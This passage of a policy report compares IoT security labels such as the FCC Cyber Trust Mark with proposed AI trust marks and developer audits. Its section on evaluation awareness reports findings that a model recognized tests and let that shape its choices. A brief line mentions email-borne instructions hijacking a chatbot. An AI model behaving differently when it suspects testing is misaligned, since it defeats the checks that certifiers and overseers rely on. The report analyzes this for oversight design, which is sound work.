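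The Larkview camera's updates are promised until the end of 2030. If the camera earned the mark in late 2027, a three-year term would expire at about the same time as the updates. With a five-year term, new units could carry the mark until late 2032, almost two years after the updates ended. The registry would show when updates end, but few buyers in the Chen study scanned the code. A three-year term would also match Singapore's maximum.

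The FCC is also considering more frequent checks after sale for baby monitors, home security cameras and products marketed to children. It is considering online information in English and Spanish and QR codes that lead to a government-hosted address, and is seeking ways to discourage counterfeit labels. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) quotes the notice as also covering administrators that "withdraw or whose authority is terminated", a practical question after UL's exit. Under the existing rules, labels from an administrator that loses its recognition stay valid unless the FCC revokes them.

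Comments are due on December 23, 2026, and replies about two weeks later. Commissioner Trusty's goal of labeled products in 2027 looks optimistic because the FCC still has to adopt standards, and administrators and laboratories have to get accredited, before anyone can test and approve a product.

Manufacturers also have to decide whether the mark is worth having. The FCC declined to create a safe harbor, which would have protected companies that met the program's requirements from lawsuits, and it did not override state law. A manufacturer with the mark could therefore still face a product liability suit after a security breach. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* advises companies to weigh the commercial benefit against the risk of making claims about their products' security. The lack of a safe harbor helps buyers, who keep their legal remedies if a labeled product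 turns out to be insecure, but it probably makes some manufacturers less willing to join.

Federal purchasing rules, however, could push vendors to get the mark. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes an executive order telling the council that writes these rules to amend them. Agencies would then require vendors of consumer IoT products to carry the mark by January 4, 2027. Mondaq's *Understanding Compliance FCC's Final Rule on IoT Cybersecurity Labeling* identifies the order as Executive Order 14306, of June 2025, and describes the label as compulsory for federal sales after the January deadline. The order appears to still be in effect, but it is unclear whether the council has amended the rules. Either way, vendors have almost no chance of complying by the deadline, because the product standards are still unsettled.

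### Whether labeled devices are compromised less often

There is no good evidence yet that labeled devices are compromised less often than others. The United States has no labeled products to study. Singapore has issued labels since 2020, and a global operation in 2025 found more than 2,700 infected devices there, including routers, in a botnet. However, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's factsheet doesn't separate labeled devices from unlabeled ones. The infected routers may have been old models from before the label became compulsory, or they may have met Level 1 and still been hacked.

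Banning universal default passwords should make attacks like Mirai's harder, so the label probably has some benefit. But manufacturers that volunteer for a label probably take security more seriously to begin with, so a simple comparison of labeled and unlabeled cameras would overstate the label's effect. For routers, there is no unlabeled group, because every new one on sale in Singapore must meet Level 1. The move to Level 2 offers a better test, if the government records how often routers of each level and age become infected before and after the change.

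## What carries over to AI trust marks

Governments and researchers who want AI systems to carry a public sign of assessment disagree about what to assess. Singapore has started with apps, the European Union with risky uses, and California with auditors. AVERI, a non-profit institute, wants to audit whole companies.

### The proposals so far

In a Reuters interview, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, described labels that would show people the right and wrong ways to use consumer apps with AI features (Free Malaysia Today, *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding ‘nutrition labels’*, 2026). The scheme may start as voluntary, and Singapore is also developing test frameworks and accrediting organizations to evaluate AI products. Her ministry, MDDI (2026), presented the labels to Parliament the same month as the interview, as a complement to baseline safety standards.

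A first version of such a label now exists for chatbots. In its *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, asks companies to publish a "chatbot info card". This descriptive label covers what the chatbot can be used for, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report problems. Each part needs at least one concrete statement, so a general claim such as "we take safety seriously" doesn't count. Companies write the cards themselves, and no outside body has to test the chatbots.

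Singapore has worked on testing separately. Its AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot in 2025 that paired testing firms with organizations using generative AI. MLex's *Singapore publishes testing report, starter kit for generative AI apps* (2025) says the results led to a step-by-step guide for developers on risks such as false answers and leaked data. The info card doesn't require anyone to use the guide.

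The EU's AI Act extends the CE mark, which manufacturers already put on toys and electrical goods to declare that they meet EU law, to AI systems in high-risk uses. The Act lets companies assess most of these systems themselves, including those for underwriting loans and deciding eligibility for social benefits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) gives both as examples of high-risk uses, but is too broad in saying that such systems need an external "conformity assessment". Outside bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed an outside check. A general chatbot that helps people write emails would normally get no CE mark.

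AVERI's proposal looks most like a graded label. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published with the institute's launch, sets out four AI Assurance Levels, from an audit of a system over a limited time (Level 1) to continuous verification meant to withstand deception (Level 4). A higher level means more confidence in the audit's findings, but a shopper used to Singapore's device labels could easily mistake it for a sign that the company's AI is safer. The levels remain a proposal, with Level 1 as the recommended baseline for companies building the most capable models.

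California has gone further in law but has avoided marking AI systems. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the act that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. A state agency has until January 1, 2028 to work out how it will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Companies don't have to hire one. The act states twice that none of this amounts to a state endorsement of any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed the state's standards would count as relevant evidence but wouldn't settle the case. According to CIO Dive, a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors.

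Other American proposals are less advanced. An Ohio bill that would have the attorney general license verification organizations was in committee in May 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 628*). The Minnesota Legislature has a similar bill, and Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft* (2026) describes a federal draft from June. Virginia's law only orders a feasibility study, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), though the state is sometimes counted as having adopted the idea.

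The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats certification of AI products as out of scope. It also judges the market too immature to benefit fully from accrediting assurance firms or certifying their methods. It starts instead with assessors, through a code of ethics and a skills framework that could lead to professional certification.

Hardly anyone proposing AI marks cites device labels as a model. Singapore's officials compare their labels to food and medicine labels. The British roadmap draws on cybersecurity, but its examples are the field's professional body and the slow, expensive certification of security products. One exception is Art and Tech's *AI Safety Risk Label, V2.0*, a mock nutrition label for technology aimed at older people, which shows the Cyber Trust Mark and the CE mark beside its own entries. The people designing AI marks therefore didn't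 make the part-by-part comparison below, and they might object to some of it.

### The parts of a device label, and what AI has

| Part | Device labels | AI in late 2026 | Could the gap close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed baseline standard | EN 303 645 and NIST's ten outcomes | Standards for security and for some assessment methods, but no agreed minimum for a chatbot's overall safety | Yes for security and data handling, but not soon for overall safety |
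| Fixed object to test | A product model running known software | A model, instructions, filters and tools that the company can change at any time | Partly, if the mark names a version and date |
| Repeatable tests | Fixed procedures, at least in Singapore | Testing guides, and answers that vary between runs | Partly, with many runs and a stated pass rate |
| Accredited laboratories | Laboratories accredited for particular products | Early accreditation of bodies that certify how companies manage AI | Yes, once there are standards to test against |
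| Registry | A planned US entry for each approved product | A planned California list of auditors | Yes, fairly cheaply |
| Renewal after updates | A limit of three years in Singapore, and proposed renewals in the US | Voluntary updates to Singapore's info card | Yes, but retesting would be frequent |
| Buyer who can act | A shopper choosing between cameras | A user who may meet the chatbot inside another product | Mostly for organizations that buy AI |

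The lack of a standard is the most important gap, because laboratories can't get accredited without one to test against. The UK government warns that certifying methods too early "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". IMDA thinks universal safety thresholds may be impractical because risks vary so much between uses. For example, frank discussion of suicide might be appropriate in a chatbot that trains counselors but not in one that helps with homework.

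Work on AI security is further along. ETSI, which publishes the European device standard, has also issued baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, is working on accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. But such a certificate covers how a company runs its AI work and doesn't show that anyone tested a particular chatbot.

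Repeatable tests are harder to design for a chatbot than for a camera. To check for a shared default password, a laboratory can look at how the factory sets passwords and compare a few units. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 relevant conversations. A tester who runs 100 of them has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and would need to run roughly 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Testing for one kind of failure at that scale is affordable if software can grade the answers, but much more expensive if a doctor has to read them. Each new topic or language also needs its own tests.

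Organizations are in a better position than individual buyers. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British trade association techUK, says purchasing teams are starting to make AI governance a contractual obligation. A hospital can demand evidence and refuse to sign without it, while someone changing a flight in an airline's app gets whichever chatbot the airline chose.

### A chatbot that changes after it passes

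Fernhill, a hypothetical general-purpose chatbot, earns a mark in January after a laboratory checks its login and encryption, confirms that deleted conversations are erased, and tests it in several thousand conversations about self-harm and medication. In March the company switches to a new underlying model. In May it lets Fernhill browse the web and read users' email. In August a travel company builds Fernhill into its own app.

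| Change | What the January result still supports | What needs another check |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Login, encryption and deletion, if those systems stay the same | All the tests of Fernhill's answers |
| Web and email access | Login to Fernhill itself | What data it now collects, and whether instructions hidden in an email can hijack it |
| Use in the travel app | The systems that Fernhill's company still runs | The travel company's login, storage, instructions and filters |

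By August the mark certifies very little about the travel app. An older version of Fernhill did pass certain tests in January, but a customer who deletes a conversation in the travel app can't infer from the mark that the travel company has deleted its own copy.

Cameras change after testing too, and NIST wants them to receive updates. But a security patch to the Larkview normally doesn't change its password system, and a laboratory can quickly confirm that. A new language model can change Fernhill's answers on any subject, including subjects nobody meant to affect.

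A partial fix would be to follow the US device rules, which let the FCC permit some changes to an approved product. An AI scheme could likewise publish a list of permitted changes. IMDA already comes close to this by suggesting that companies update the info card after a switch to a model that behaves significantly differently, a major change to the filters, a new capability such as web browsing, or widespread use for an unplanned high-risk purpose. Interface changes and minor model upgrades may not need an update. The weakness is that the company decides what counts as significant. A scheme with outside testing would do better to require a short automated retest after every model change and suspend the mark if the company skips it.

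The travel company should need its own mark, perhaps reusing some of Fernhill's evidence, though it may not be able to vouch for all of it. IMDA doesn't expect companies that build on someone else's model to attest to details they can't verify, such as the model developer's internal safety tests. That is reasonable for a voluntary card, but a mark meant to cover the whole product would be incomplete without those details.

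### When the model recognizes the test

All of this assumes that a chatbot behaves the same way in the laboratory as it does with customers. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a reason to doubt that. It reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

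A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving better as a result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to capturing the effect on behavior. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state review transcripts of its automated audits. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, a judge found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. A model might be more careful when it suspects a test, or it might take risks because it thinks nothing is real. A certifier would need an estimate of this effect before it could say how far a pass in the laboratory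 applies outside it.

A camera's default password is the same whether a tester or a customer types it in, and nothing in an ordinary camera detects who is using it. A dishonest manufacturer could deliberately write software to detect a laboratory, as Volkswagen did to pass emissions tests on its diesel cars. Device schemes can deter this by requiring sworn declarations and testing samples of products already on sale. But a language model can learn to recognize tests during training without anyone intending it, so the company could sign an honest declaration and still be wrong about how its product behaves.

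Testers can try to work around models' awareness of evaluation by making tests more realistic, looking at the model's internal state, or comparing test results with records of real use, where privacy rules allow. None of these methods yet gives a laboratory a simple pass or fail. In earlier tests, AISI found no case of a model sabotaging research unprompted, but its caveats included models' growing awareness of evaluation, which a shield on a download page has no room to explain.

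The problem also doesn't affect every test equally. A model's beliefs about its situation don't change whether a company encrypts stored conversations or sells them to advertisers.

### The case for a narrow mark

The best argument for limiting an AI mark to security, data handling and disclosure is that all three can be checked. A laboratory can test logins and encryption, and an auditor can compare a company's data practices with its promises. Anyone can check whether a chatbot tells users that it is an AI and which version they are using. Users also care about data handling. IMDA found that worries about data, such as exposure of personal information and targeted advertising, were among the most common in its interviews with chatbot users in Singapore. CMU similarly found that device buyers want to know where their data go.

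The objection is that people will assume the mark covers more than it does. IMDA cites a reported 2025 case in which a man was hospitalized after replacing table salt with sodium bromide on a chatbot's recommendation. It also mentions lawyers who filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot had made up. Both chatbots could have had perfect encryption and an accurate privacy policy. If they had also carried an official mark, the man and the lawyers might have trusted them more.

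One response is to name the mark after what was checked. "Data handling checked" is a much narrower claim than "trusted AI", and the mark could include a note that nobody has assessed the chatbot's advice. Disclaimers that appear elsewhere protect users less. California's agency, for example, has to publish its non-endorsement statement on its website, where few chatbot users are likely to see it.

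People already trust chatbots without any mark, so a narrow mark would at least reward companies for handling data well, but it could still add to misplaced trust. Researchers could test this by showing people the same chatbot with and without the mark and asking whether they would follow its medical advice. If the mark raised trust in the advice even when its name stated the scope, that would be reason enough to stop the scheme. Until someone runs that experiment, a narrow mark with an explicit name seems worth piloting, but a general AI trust mark doesn't.

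### Auditing the developer instead

A narrow mark leaves the most serious risks to some other form of oversight, such as the developer audits Illinois has chosen. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act as enacted. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the act is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most capable models, starting in 2028.

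An audit of a developer handles constant updates better than a product mark does, because the auditor can examine how the company decides whether a new version is safe to release. An audit can also catch risks that a mark would miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors cover information security, safety decisions and AI systems used only inside the company. Device schemes already do a little of this when they collect evidence about the manufacturer's conduct.

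But an audit's value depends on the auditor's access and independence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of an Anthropic report on the risks of its own models. The reviewers, from the evaluation group METR, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or blocked its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. They also expect different terms in future. Still, readers of such a review must rely on the company's restraint, whereas the FCC can review any label administrator's decision.

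Under California's law, a designated auditor may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. A company could still prefer auditors with a reputation for leniency, much as a camera manufacturer can choose among label administrators. The UK government reports two other problems for assessors. Companies are often unwilling to give them the information they need, because of commercial secrecy or fear of exposing their systems, and assessors struggle to hire people with the right mix of skills.

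Audits also do little for someone choosing a chatbot. A traveler wouldn't learn from a good audit of the company behind Fernhill's model what the travel company does with her messages, and the Illinois law applies only to large developers, so it probably wouldn't cover the travel company. A narrow product mark could cover the travel app's security and data handling, while the audit covered how the developer tests and releases the underlying model.
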